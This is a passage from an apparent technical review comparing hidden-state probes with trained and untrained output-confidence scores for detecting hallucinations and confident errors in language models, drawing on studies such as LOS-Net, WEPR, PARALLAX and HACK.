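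On the six factual rows, the probe leads the best untrained score by 0.132 on average. LOS-Net closes 0.074 of that gap, or 56%, and R is the remaining 0.058. Labels alone explain only part of LOS-Net's improvement, since training on just the chosen tokens adds about 0.03 on average and nothing for Llama on HotpotQA. Most of the improvement comes from the rest of the distribution, which the untrained scores in this comparison ignore, so the results support weak baselines as an explanation more than unequal supervision.

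### How fair the comparison is

The untrained scores for Mistral and Llama are identical in the two papers, so the set-ups are probably similar, although the test splits may differ. The probe's result for Mistral on HotpotQA is uncertain because Bar-Shalom and colleagues give 0.799 in one table and 0.827 in another.

The detectors also differ in flexibility. LOS-Net is a transformer that takes the whole answer as input, while the probe is linear and takes one hidden state. ACT-ViT, the main detector in *Beyond Token Probes*, is a closer match for LOS-Net. It pools neighbouring layers, then applies a small transformer to the hidden states from all layers and tokens. With separate training on each dataset, ACT-ViT scores 0.088 higher than LOS-Net on average in the six factual rows. LOS-Net closes only 46% of the gap to this stronger hidden-state detector.

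However, the untrained scores were weaker than they needed to be because they covered the whole response. For Mistral on HotpotQA, the lowest token probability in the response had an AUC of 0.58. When Orgad and colleagues restricted the same score to the exact answer, it reached 0.76, higher than the 0.729 that LOS-Net reached with 10,000 labels. The probe also improved when restricted to the exact answer, reaching 0.85, so it still led the untrained score by 0.09.

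The tests for fabricated entities in long answers already restrict the token scores to each entity's tokens. If LOS-Net's training mainly taught it to find the answer within a response, similar training would therefore help less on those tests.

LOS-Net needs few probabilities per token. With the top 10 instead of the top 1,000, its AUC fell slightly on some datasets and barely changed on others. But LOS-Net discards the information about which token each probability belongs to, however many probabilities it keeps, so these results cannot show that ten are enough for the best possible output detector. The probe used by Fedzechkina and colleagues had that information, which may explain why it lost about half of its advantage on colour when it was given only the top 20 logits.

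LOS-Net also learns patterns specific to its training data. On a new dataset or model, without further training, it did better than chance but no better than simple probability scores. After ten passes through the new training data, it beat the best untrained score in 15 of 18 transfers between models and 15 of 18 between datasets. Probes trained on trivia had a similar problem on long answers, so dependence on matching labels is not unique to hidden states.

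Bar-Shalom and colleagues report better transfer for ACT-ViT, which had much more varied training than LOS-Net. After training on 14 combinations of model and dataset, it beat the best untrained score on the remaining one in 13 of 15 cases. However, in the paper's table on transfer to new models, the best untrained score for Qwen is exactly 0.50 on all five datasets, although the main results include scores of up to 0.748. If the 15 cases used the same figures, up to five of the 13 wins were against a baseline set at chance.

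### A detector with 31 parameters

LOS-Net changes the labels, the input and the type of classifier all at once. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) makes a simpler comparison between a trained and an untrained detector that use the same 15 log-probabilities per token.

Each probability makes a contribution to the entropy. For the token ranked k at position j, with probability pₖⱼ, it is

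sₖⱼ = −pₖⱼ log₂ pₖⱼ

The untrained score, the entropy production rate (EPR), adds up the 15 entropy contributions at each position and averages the sums over the answer. This is the ordinary average entropy without the tail of the distribution. In a sample of 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-24B, the tail beyond the top 10 held less than 0.01% of the probability at the median token.

The trained version, WEPR, gives each rank its own weights:

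WEPR = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ · (average of sₖⱼ over j) + Σₖ γₖ · (maximum of sₖⱼ over j)

With 15 ranks, the method has 31 parameters, which logistic regression fits to labelled answers. The averages measure uncertainty across the whole answer, and the maxima detect a single uncertain token in an otherwise confident answer.

If a model splits its probability evenly between two names, the entropy is 1 bit. If at another position it gives one token 0.88 and twelve others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.96 bits. EPR treats the two positions as almost the same. WEPR can learn from the labels that one pattern accompanies errors more often than the other, because the contributions to the entropy come from different ranks.

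Moslonka and colleagues trained WEPR only on TriviaQA and never split answers to the same question between the training and test data. Gemma-3-12B labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, and human annotators agreed with its labels in 95.7% of 1,333 cases. The researchers then tested the same weights on WebQuestions, another set of short factual questions, and on a company's annual report. The table gives EPR's AUC before the slash and WEPR's after it.

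| Model | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.746 / 0.820 | 0.625 / 0.648 | 0.810 / 0.828 |
| Falcon-3-10B | 0.754 / 0.841 | 0.682 / 0.732 | 0.828 / 0.893 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 0.782 / 0.854 | 0.652 / 0.666 | 0.910 / 0.936 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.814 / 0.858 | 0.654 / 0.726 | 0.731 / 0.818 |

Training adds 0.07 on average on TriviaQA and 0.04 on WebQuestions. These gains come from only 31 parameters, and they partly carry over to a different dataset, whereas LOS-Net's gains did not without retraining. Some of the improvement must come from the maxima, which EPR lacks, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the labels. In the test with Falcon-3-10B on TriviaQA, using more than 8 to 10 probabilities per token brought little benefit.

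The annual-report results are less relevant than they look. The test had 50 questions about one 81-page report, and the detector had to identify the answers the model had written without the relevant page. This tests whether the detector can recognize missing context, but a model can answer correctly without the page and can still make mistakes when it has the page.

For all four models on TriviaQA, WEPR also beat SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with ten further samples. An output score that needs no extra sampling can therefore be a much stronger baseline than those in most probe papers. But the study did not include a hidden-state probe, so it measures T but not R. It also covers only short answers, and Moslonka and colleagues note that WEPR can miss errors the model makes with low entropy.

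### When output confidence beats a trained probe

If weak baselines explain much of the advantage, a good confidence score should sometimes beat a trained probe. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found this in *Detection Without Correction*, a study of seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen-2.5 families. Although the linear probes were trained on labels, output confidence had a higher AUC for every model with more than 410 million parameters. The difference was 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B.

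The choice of models may explain part of this result. GPT-2 and Pythia are base models, so post-training has not distorted their token probabilities. Orgad and colleagues also found no lead for probes on TriviaQA with base models. Timing may also matter. Roy and colleagues mainly value probes for flagging risky questions before the model writes anything, but a probe that reads only the question cannot take the answer into account. By contrast, the Llama models in the long-answer tests are instruction-tuned, and their probes read the finished entity.

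### PARALLAX and the text-only baseline

Poor test data can inflate a detector's results as much as a poor baseline can. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B and a smaller selection on 11 other models, using six question-and-answer datasets. In four of the six, the prompt contained both a correct and a fabricated answer, so a detector could succeed by matching text, without any information about what the model knows.

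To measure this, they built a baseline called TxtEmb that uses no model at all. It represents each answer by its words, with more weight on rarer ones, and computes the cosine similarity between the fabricated answer and the reference answer:

s = cos(tfidf(fabricated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

TxtEmb had an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used set of general questions, and 0.89 on a set of legal questions. Several hidden-state methods also scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on HaluEval. One of these methods fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

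TxtEmb is an imperfect control, though. As written, its formula gives both answers to a question the same value, so it could not tell them apart. The researchers presumably compared each answer with the reference, which means TxtEmb uses the correct answer. Its high score then shows that text matching works when the reference is available, but a hidden-state detector has the reference only if it is in the prompt. A better control would be a classifier trained on the text of the question and answer, with the same labels as the probe.

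The most useful results come from HaluBench, whose prompts do not contain the correct answer, and TruthfulQA, where TxtEmb was weakest. One hidden-state detector is SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's method, which *PARALLAX* implements as a logistic regression on one layer. Another is the researchers' own probe, DRIFT, which averages the hidden states over the answer at four upper layers and fits a logistic regression to the differences between layers. This DRIFT is unrelated to the 2026 method of the same name by Bhatnagar and colleagues. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

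| Detector | HaluBench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, untrained | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Classifier on log-probability statistics | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Hidden-state methods without correctness labels | 0.31–0.68 | 0.43–0.59 |
| SAPLMA | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| TxtEmb | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Hidden states without labels do little better than an untrained average log-probability, so the sceptics are right that training matters a great deal. With labels, hidden states do much better than log-probabilities. For SAPLMA, T is 0.20 and R is 0.15 on HaluBench, and T is 0.11 and R is 0.13 on TruthfulQA. Across all 12 models, SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT.

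Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that detection must use internal representations because fabricated and supported answers have almost the same average log-probability. Their own classifier is evidence against this, since it reaches 0.76 on HaluBench using the minimum, variance, slope and other statistics of the same log-probabilities.

### Problems with the PARALLAX results

Inconsistencies in the paper make the value of R on HaluBench uncertain. DRIFT scores 0.915 on HaluBench in the main results, but a DRIFT probe trained and tested on HaluBench scores only 0.804 in a table on transfer between datasets. With the lower score, its lead over the log-probability classifier would shrink from about 0.15 to 0.04. The paper also reports TxtEmb's score on HaluBench as 0.77 in one place and near 0.50 in another. It lists the log-probability classifier as needing no labels, but describes it as a logistic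 regression, which needs labels for training.

HaluBench may also be too easy. The best detector there did about as well with 20 training examples as with all 400. This suggests that probes don't need thousands of labels to outperform the baselines. But a probe that learns from 20 examples may be relying on an obvious difference in style or length between the fabricated and supported answers, which a text classifier could also detect.

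The labels came with the datasets, so the tested models were probably run on answers written by other models or people. That would hurt detection with log-probabilities more than detection with probes, which did almost as well on other models' answers in experiments by Obeso and colleagues.

On RAGTruth, the other dataset without answers in the prompt, nearly every method was close to chance, including SAPLMA with an AUC of 0.46 and DRIFT with 0.47. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe 0.57 as the ceiling, although their table includes one method at 0.78. They also treat RAGTruth as unsolved for hidden-state detectors. But DRIFT averages over the whole answer, so a short unsupported passage has little effect on its input. Token-level methods might do much better, as entropy did at the first token of such passages in Snel and Oh's study.

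### What the remaining lead could come from

LOS-Net, WEPR and the log-probability classifier receive neither hidden states nor the words of the answer. Part of R may therefore come from the text, which is available to anyone who can read the answer. None of these studies trained a detector on the text and the token probabilities together.

The studies also test whole answers, most of them short, rather than fabricated entities in long answers. On factual questions, LOS-Net and WEPR gained roughly 0.07 from training. If a trained output detector gained as much on the Llama tests, the linear probe's lead on LongFact would shrink from 0.09 to about 0.02 for the 8B model, and from 0.16 to about 0.09 for the 70B model. On HealthBench's medical questions, the 70B lead would still be about 0.16. A gain of 0.20, as on HaluBench, would remove nearly all of these leads. A gain that large seems unlikely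 because the token scores in the Llama tests already cover only each entity's tokens, which leaves less room for improvement. Training could account for most of the 8B probe's lead on LongFact, but probably for less than half of the 70B probe's lead on HealthBench.

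## How much is left when output signals are combined first

The two views lead to different predictions only once a detector has already learned from the text and the token probabilities together. Hidden states should still improve this detector by a clear margin if they contain knowledge that the model's outputs do not show, but they should add almost nothing if labels and weak baselines explain the probe's lead. Li and colleagues tested this in 2026 and found that hidden states improved the detector in every main comparison, but by 0.002 to 0.06 AUC, far less than the usual gap between a probe and raw entropy.

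### Two tasks with checkable answers

Both tasks come from cybersecurity, where a model's answers can be checked against public catalogues and answer keys. In the recall task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and has to give its identifier in one of two standard catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK and CWE. A response counts as an error if it contains an identifier that is not in the catalogue and was not copied from the prompt. A real identifier counts as correct even if it belongs to a different technique or weakness. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 8,664 usable responses to 1,508 prompts, 8% contained a fabricated identifier, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

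The other task is multiple choice, with four options per question. Qwen got 318 of 1,750 questions wrong, and Llama got 328 of 1,746.

### Five blocks and a stack

Li and colleagues sorted the output signals into five blocks. The table describes each block and gives the AUC it reached on its own for Qwen.

| Block | Identifiers | AUC | Multiple choice | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | The identifier strings | 0.983 | The chosen letter | 0.488 |
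| Surface form | Length, format, number and position of identifiers | 0.666 | Option lengths, word overlap | 0.533 |
| Text | The full response | 0.929 | The chosen option | 0.530 |
| Generation and sampling | Token scores, agreement among samples, stated confidence | 0.802 | Scores of the four letters, agreement among samples | 0.826 |
| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | 0.646 | Question and all options | 0.578 |

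A single classifier would struggle with this mixture, since the text blocks have tens of thousands of word and character features and the multiple-choice sampling block has six numbers. Li and colleagues therefore used two-level stacking. At the lower level, a separate logistic regression for each block turns its features into one score. At the upper level, another logistic regression weighs the five scores:

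combined score = a₀ + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ + a₄s₄ + a₅s₅

The detector with hidden states has one more term, a₆s₆, where s₆ is the score of a linear probe on a layer 70% of the way up the model. For identifiers, the probe reads the average hidden state over the identifier's tokens, and for multiple choice, the state at the answer letter. The researchers refit the weights but keep the five block scores and the test items the same. The conditional gain is the difference in AUC between the detectors with and without hidden states.

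A classifier with 50,000 word features can nearly memorise its training examples. If the upper level of the stack were trained on the classifier's scores for those same examples, it would give that classifier too much weight. To avoid this, the researchers split each training set into three parts and scored each part with classifiers trained on the other two. For testing, they used five outer folds, holding out one at a time from both levels. All six responses to each prompt in the recall task stayed in the same fold, so the detectors were never tested on a prompt they had seen in training. The results are averages over three repetitions.

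The researchers fixed the main analysis for Qwen before they looked at the labels. The Llama results are exploratory.

### The gains

The table gives AUCs, with 95% confidence intervals for the gain. In the last row, the text block also includes everything Llama wrote.

| Task | Model | Output signals | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
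| Identifiers | Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |
| Multiple choice, full response | Llama | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) |

None of the intervals includes zero, so hidden states add at least some information beyond the output signals on both tasks. On identifiers, the probe alone scores about 0.05 lower than the output signals, but combining the two still works better than using the output signals alone.

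The last two rows show that an incomplete baseline can inflate the gain. Llama's median response is 886 characters long, but the original text block contained only the option it chose, not its explanation. Adding the explanation raised the baseline by 0.022 and left the combined detector almost unchanged, so Llama's gain fell by a third, and this lower figure is the better estimate. Qwen usually answers with a single letter, so there was no explanation to add and its gain barely changed (0.0277).

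Qwen's two gains were similar when measured as shares of the pairs that the output signals misordered. Llama's were also similar, at about 14% on identifiers and 17% on multiple choice, once its explanation was included in the baseline.

### Qwen's multiple-choice result, step by step

Without the generation and sampling block, the baseline would consist of the question, the options, the chosen letter and some surface features. Its AUC would be 0.568, not much better than guessing, and adding the probe would raise it to 0.825. A paper that reported only this comparison could say that hidden states add 0.257 over a combination of four kinds of output signal, which would be true but very misleading.

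With the six generation and sampling numbers restored, the baseline scores 0.820 without hidden states. Adding the probe raises the score to 0.849. This gain of 0.029 is about a ninth of the gain when those six numbers were left out.

Together, the probe and the six numbers raise the AUC by 0.280, from 0.568 to 0.849. Removing the probe lowers the AUC by 0.029, and removing the six numbers lowers it by 0.024. The remaining 0.228, about four fifths of the gain, is available from either source. On this task, the probe mostly recovers uncertainty that also shows up in the model's answer probabilities and repeated samples.

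The 0.029 lead slightly overstates what hidden states add. The generation and sampling block scored 0.826 alone, and adding the other four blocks made the baseline 0.006 worse, probably because the upper level gave some weight to blocks that were mostly noise. The full detector leads that single block by 0.023. The researchers had anticipated this problem and set a limit that the combined baseline could score no more than 0.02 below any single block, so the 0.006 drop is acceptable by their standard.

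The size of the gain also depends on the probe. With a small neural network in place of the linear probe, the gain on multiple choice fell to 0.0045, with an interval that includes zero. With boosted decision trees, it was 0.023. The network had thousands of inputs and fewer than 1,800 questions to learn from, so its smaller gain probably reflects overfitting rather than an absence of information. To get more out of the hidden states on identifiers, Li and colleagues rewrote each identifier as a sentence stating that it exists in the catalogue and trained the probe on the hidden states for that sentence. The probe's AUC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but its gain over the output signals rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

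### Memorised identifiers

The recall task sounds like the closest match to fabricated citations, but its headline result says little about them. The identifier string alone gives an AUC of 0.983, because whether a code exists never changes and the same codes appear again and again. Qwen's responses contain about 10,000 mentions of only 870 distinct identifiers, and roughly 94% of the mentions in a test fold also occur in the training data. A classifier can simply memorise which codes are fake. (Anyone who has the catalogue could look them up and would need no detector at all.)

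A more conventional study of the same data would have compared the probe's 0.944 with the 0.802 from generation and sampling signals and attributed the 0.14 difference to hidden states. The probe may have been memorising codes too.

Li and colleagues planned a test on identifiers that the detectors had never seen, but could not run it. When they linked responses that shared a prompt or an identifier, 99% of the responses ended up in one connected group, which they could not divide between training and test data.

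The closest substitute divided the identifiers into five fixed sets and tested on one set at a time, with labels and hidden states that covered only the identifiers in that set. This changes the task, so the numbers are not directly comparable with the main results. The output baseline scored 0.809, the probe 0.832 and the two together 0.838, a gain of 0.029 over the baseline (0.014 to 0.043). With less opportunity to memorise, the gain on identifiers is about the same as on multiple choice. For fabricated names and citations, which rarely repeat, 0.029 is a better guide than 0.0016. One weakness is that the combined baseline may have scored more than 0.02 below its own generation and sampling block here. After the researchers repaired a numerical fault in that block, the baseline passed the check and the gain was 0.027.

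### A demanding baseline with a weak reader

The sampling features make the baseline stronger than any single-pass score. The model answers each question six times and the detector uses the agreement among the answers, whereas a probe needs only one answer. Li and colleagues did not separate agreement from the token scores, so the probe's gain over token scores alone is unknown. That gain could be well above 0.029, and it matters more for a monitor that runs while the model writes.

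Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. On logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. But when a detector already used agreement among several finished answers, adding the probe made no measurable difference to decisions about when to abstain.

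The text part of Li and colleagues' baseline is weak, however. It counts words and short character sequences, so it doesn't capture how an argument proceeds or whether a claim is plausible. Kirin fine-tuned a language model to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens as the probe, and the model did about as well as the probe. Adding such a model to the baseline might shrink the gains on multiple choice further, particularly for Llama, where word counts from the explanations were already somewhat informative.

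Question difficulty is another output-side signal that a baseline can leave out, and a probe may then gain by learning to recognise hard questions. Kirin found that hidden states at the end of the reasoning added 0.095 over a baseline of answer length and token confidence on two sets of logic questions. On the newer set, adding question length and the number of proof steps to the baseline cut the gain to 0.032, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.098. On the older set, the gain remained after the same change. Kirin also reports a gain of 0.066 on school mathematics problems, from 0.731 to 0.797, but warns that many of those labels reflect whether the model ran out of tokens rather than whether it was wrong.

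*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) supports similar caution with a simpler comparison. Compared with the strongest baseline built from prompt features, hidden states raised accuracy at predicting correct answers by 2.4 percentage points, but lowered it by 2.5 points on obscure questions. Both differences are smaller than the variation between test folds.

### Earlier comparisons under one classifier

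Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023) gave activations and output features the same training before Li and colleagues did. In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, they trained identical small networks on either the model's full next-token distribution or the activations of the last layer's feed-forward block. They took both inputs just before the first token of the answer, so neither had the timing advantage that probes usually have. The questions covered capitals, company founders, birthplaces and trivia, and six models with 7 to 40 billion parameters answered them.

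The network trained on activations had a higher AUC than the one trained on output signals in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and question type, averaging 0.73 against 0.65. The gap was largest for birthplaces, at about 0.12, and smallest for trivia, at about 0.05. Both networks had the same labels, so unequal supervision can't explain the result.

The chosen position may explain some of this, though. The first token was a line break in 96% of the responses, so the distribution there mostly reflects the probability of starting a new line, while the activations can already reflect what the model is about to generate. Averaging the distributions over the whole response brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary tests, but averaging over up to 100 tokens would dilute the few that contain the answer.

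Snyder and colleagues also trained one network on all the signals together, including attention scores and a measure of how much each word of the question influenced the answer. This should have given a conditional gain, but the AUC fell to an average of about 0.62 for the three larger models, compared with 0.74 for the feed-forward activations alone. Extra inputs can't hurt an ideal classifier, so the drop shows only that training failed. The researchers attribute the failure to the number of inputs and the mixed architecture. Stacking avoids much of this difficulty by reducing each source to one score before combining them.

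Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner measurement in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*. They trained random forests, which average the votes of many small decision trees. For free-form answers, their grey-box detector used 20 features, such as the maximum, minimum, average and spread of the token entropies in the question and the answer. For multiple choice, it used the sorted probabilities of the four letters and their entropy. The white-box detector kept all of these features and added 300 entries of the middle layer's hidden states, selected for their association with correctness. The difference in AUC between the two detectors is therefore a conditional gain, although Liu and colleagues do not call it that. The table gives the AUC without and with hidden states, in that order, separated by a slash. CoQA questions ask about a passage in the prompt, and the translations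 are from French to English.

| Task | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.866 / 0.882 | 0.811 / 0.897 | 0.861 / 0.874 |
| CoQA | 0.737 / 0.762 | 0.667 / 0.807 | 0.737 / 0.769 |
| Translation | 0.829 / 0.855 | 0.724 / 0.779 | 0.724 / 0.745 |
| MMLU | 0.776 / 0.833 | 0.698 / 0.719 | 0.793 / 0.830 |

All 12 gains are positive, with a median of 0.029. On MMLU, which is multiple choice like the cybersecurity questions, they range from 0.021 to 0.057, which includes the 0.029 and 0.039 that Li and colleagues found. The agreement is reassuring because the two groups used different classifiers, layers and questions. But the baseline of Liu and colleagues included neither repeated samples nor the text of the answer, so their gains should be larger than those of Li and colleagues, and most are not.

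The largest gains, 0.086 and 0.140, are both for Llama-2-7B, and they seem to come from a problem with its token scores. On TriviaQA, the probability of the least likely token in the answer gave an AUC of 0.565 for this model and about 0.85 for the other two. Perhaps Llama-2 kept writing after it had answered, and the extra text dominated the score. Gemma-7B's hidden states, computed from Llama-2's finished answers, predicted errors on TriviaQA even better than Llama-2's own did (0.925 compared with 0.897, with each model's token scores included), so another model could get much of the gain by reading the text.

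Training on labels without hidden states helped less here than it did for LOS-Net and the other trained output detectors. The grey-box forest beat the best untrained score by an average of only 0.017, and adding hidden states gained another 0.044. Choosing the best untrained score separately for each test favours the untrained scores, but the pattern still fits the hidden-knowledge view better than the sceptical one.

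Hidden states added less for Gemma and Llama-3 when Liu and colleagues trained detectors on TriviaQA and tested them on CoQA, or the reverse. The four gains for these models were between 0.013 and 0.032 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and between zero and 0.011 when they came from different ones. Llama-2 kept nearly all of its gain, as one would expect if its token scores were faulty on both datasets. So for Gemma and Llama-3, whose token scores were sound, most of what hidden states added was specific to the dataset.

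### Long answers

None of these experiments used long-form prose, and no study published in 2026 appears to have combined the output signals first and then added hidden states to detect fabricated entities in long answers. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* builds the kind of baseline such a test would need, but does not add hidden states. It gives each token 33 features, which cover the wording, the overlap with a source document, the output of an entailment model and the token scores of a separate language model.

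The closest experiment on long answers is older. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, had Mistral-7B write biographies, split them into individual claims and used GPT-4o to label each claim. They then trained uncertainty heads, small transformers with about 10 million parameters that read features of every token and score one claim at a time. Keeping the architecture fixed, they compared several sets of features on held-out biographies, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve:

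| Input to the head | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.582 |
| Attention weights and token probabilities | 0.642 |
| All three | 0.589 |

Adding hidden states made the detector worse by 0.053. As with the combined network of Snyder and colleagues, the drop reflects a failure of training rather than a lack of information. Heads that included hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while heads with attention weights could train for more than ten. In practice, thousands of extra inputs per token can do more harm through overfitting than good through the information they add, even with 3,300 biography prompts to train on.

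The results from Shelmanov and colleagues do not settle how much hidden states add to output signals, because attention weights are also internal to the model. The comparison would require a head trained on token probabilities alone, which they do not report.

The paper's main results compare single detectors. On biographies, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.42 for average token entropy, 0.50 for claim-conditioned probability (CCP), and 0.54 for a small neural network trained on the hidden states of other biographies. Replacing entropy with CCP, which also needs no training, cut the hidden-state detector's lead by two thirds. On other subjects, such as films, landmarks and inventions, the same detector ranged from 0.03 behind CCP to 0.15 ahead. CCP was weakest on books, events and landmarks, where the hidden-state detector led by 0.07 to 0.15.

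The standalone results of Obeso and colleagues put some limits on what the missing test could find. For the 8B Llama model on LongFact, a conditional gain as small as the 0.029 from Qwen's multiple-choice questions is quite plausible, because training on labels might bring the output signals that close to the probe. For the 70B model on HealthBench, the output signals would have to improve from 0.647 to 0.844 for the gain to be that small. This would require either a much better method of reading the text or a better use of repeated samples than semantic entropy, which did worse than plain entropy there.

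## Errors made with high confidence

In most tests, adding hidden states raised the AUC of a well-built output detector by a few hundredths. That gain could reflect slightly better detection of every kind of error or much better detection of confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives with high probability or repeats across samples. Better detection of confident errors would be more useful, because a token score cannot flag them without also flagging most of the correct answers. Any detector that finds them must use something other than the model's uncertainty about the next token. It may use knowledge held in the hidden states, but it may also use the difficulty of the question or the wording of the answer.

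### Three kinds of confident error

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the national animal of Greenland, and it correctly named the polar bear in all six attempts. When the prompt also asked for truthful and accurate answers, it named the Arctic fox. If the model gives "Arctic fox" a high probability, token scores will miss the error. But the model still stores the right answer, so a probe might detect the conflict.

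A model may also have learned a falsehood. If its training text often repeats the myth that Einstein failed mathematics at school, the model may store this claim in the same way as it stores his birthplace, and a probe could not then distinguish the two from the model's hidden states.

The third cause is a strong but misleading association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. (The paper also gives "Obama studied in Chicago" as a true statement based on the same association, but he taught there and did not study there.) These causes can overlap, since a model that makes this mistake may well answer "Honolulu" when the question is worded differently.

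### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied errors on questions that a model can answer. They generated six answers to each trivia question, one by taking the most likely token at each step and five by sampling at temperature 0.5. They counted a question as known if all six answers matched the reference answer. They then asked the known questions again with a different prompt opening, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

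They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from wrong ones:

T* = the value of t that minimises (wrong answers with certainty above t) + (correct answers with certainty below t)

The threshold for certainty was calculated on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. In the natural proportions, where wrong answers are rare, it would have been lower, and more errors would have counted as certain.

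Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the confidence threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The later study, *HACK*, used 56 prompts that were more ordinary, such as plain requests for help, and found average shares of 9% to 43%.

These shares overstate the problem in two ways. First, "certain" means only that an answer falls on the side of the threshold where correct answers are more common. For Mistral-7B in one setting, that threshold was a first-token probability of only 0.5, although its instruction-tuned version is more worrying, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Second, the shares are fractions of the errors on questions the model knew, and such errors are uncommon. With the ordinary prompts in *HACK*, Mistral gave wrong answers to about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it knew, and about 18% of such errors were certain by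 token probability, which comes to less than 1% of the questions it knew. The same calculation gives nearly 4% on Natural Questions, a harder set.

The same high-confidence errors tend to recur when the prompt changes, so they are not just noise. For Llama on Natural Questions, two prompts shared an average of 26% of their high-confidence errors, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

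Six correct answers are only indirect evidence that a model has stored a fact. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested this evidence with steering, which shifts a model's activations from those typical of wrong answers towards those typical of correct ones. Steering adds no new facts, so it should help only when the model already has the right answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had always got wrong.

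*HACK* also tested how well different methods prevent high-confidence errors on questions whose answers the model knows. Its main measure, the CM-Score, is the share of these errors that a method avoids, usually by having the model abstain. Averaged over six models, prompts that asked the model to reflect scored lowest, abstaining when the model was uncertain scored higher, and linear probes scored higher still. Training the probes on a larger share of high-confidence errors helped a little more. The probes were also the only method that did nearly as well on high-confidence errors as on errors in general.

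The comparison with uncertainty-based methods is close to circular, because the researchers selected the test errors for their low uncertainty. The CM-Score also does not penalise false alarms, which the study reports separately, so a method can raise its score by abstaining more often. The probes performed only barely worse on these low-uncertainty errors, which is a more useful finding. But the test covers only questions the model can answer, so it cannot show whether probes detect falsehoods the model has learned.

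### Errors repeated in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied confident errors without first checking what the model knew. It calls an error self-consistent if 15 samples all have the same meaning as the model's top answer. On a set of science questions, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so as Qwen models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Other errors became much rarer, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of all errors. This may help explain why, in the tests by Obeso and colleagues, entropy did worse on TriviaQA for the 70B Llama model than for the 8B model.

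The table shows AUCs on TriviaQA for separating errors from correct answers, with self-consistent errors before the slash and inconsistent errors after it. The probes are small neural networks, trained separately for each kind of error.

| Model | Token probability | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.52 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.93 |
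| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.85 | 0.44 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.96 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.91 |

Semantic entropy is zero for every self-consistent error, so such an error can tie with a correct answer but never score higher. If 90% of the correct answers are also unanimous, the AUC is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. (The one value above 0.5 is possible if the score came from a fresh set of samples.)

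The probes also do worse on self-consistent errors, but their performance drops much less than that of the output scores. Across TriviaQA and the science questions, their lead over the best untrained score was 0.07 to 0.21 on self-consistent errors and −0.02 to 0.06 on inconsistent ones. Most of the probes' advantage over the output scores therefore came from self-consistent errors, which sampling cannot detect.

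The lead would probably be smaller in practice, because a probe would have to handle both kinds of error at once and might face questions unlike those in its training data. On self-consistent errors, probes trained on one set of questions and tested on the other scored between 0.69 and 0.79.

### Errors built on real associations

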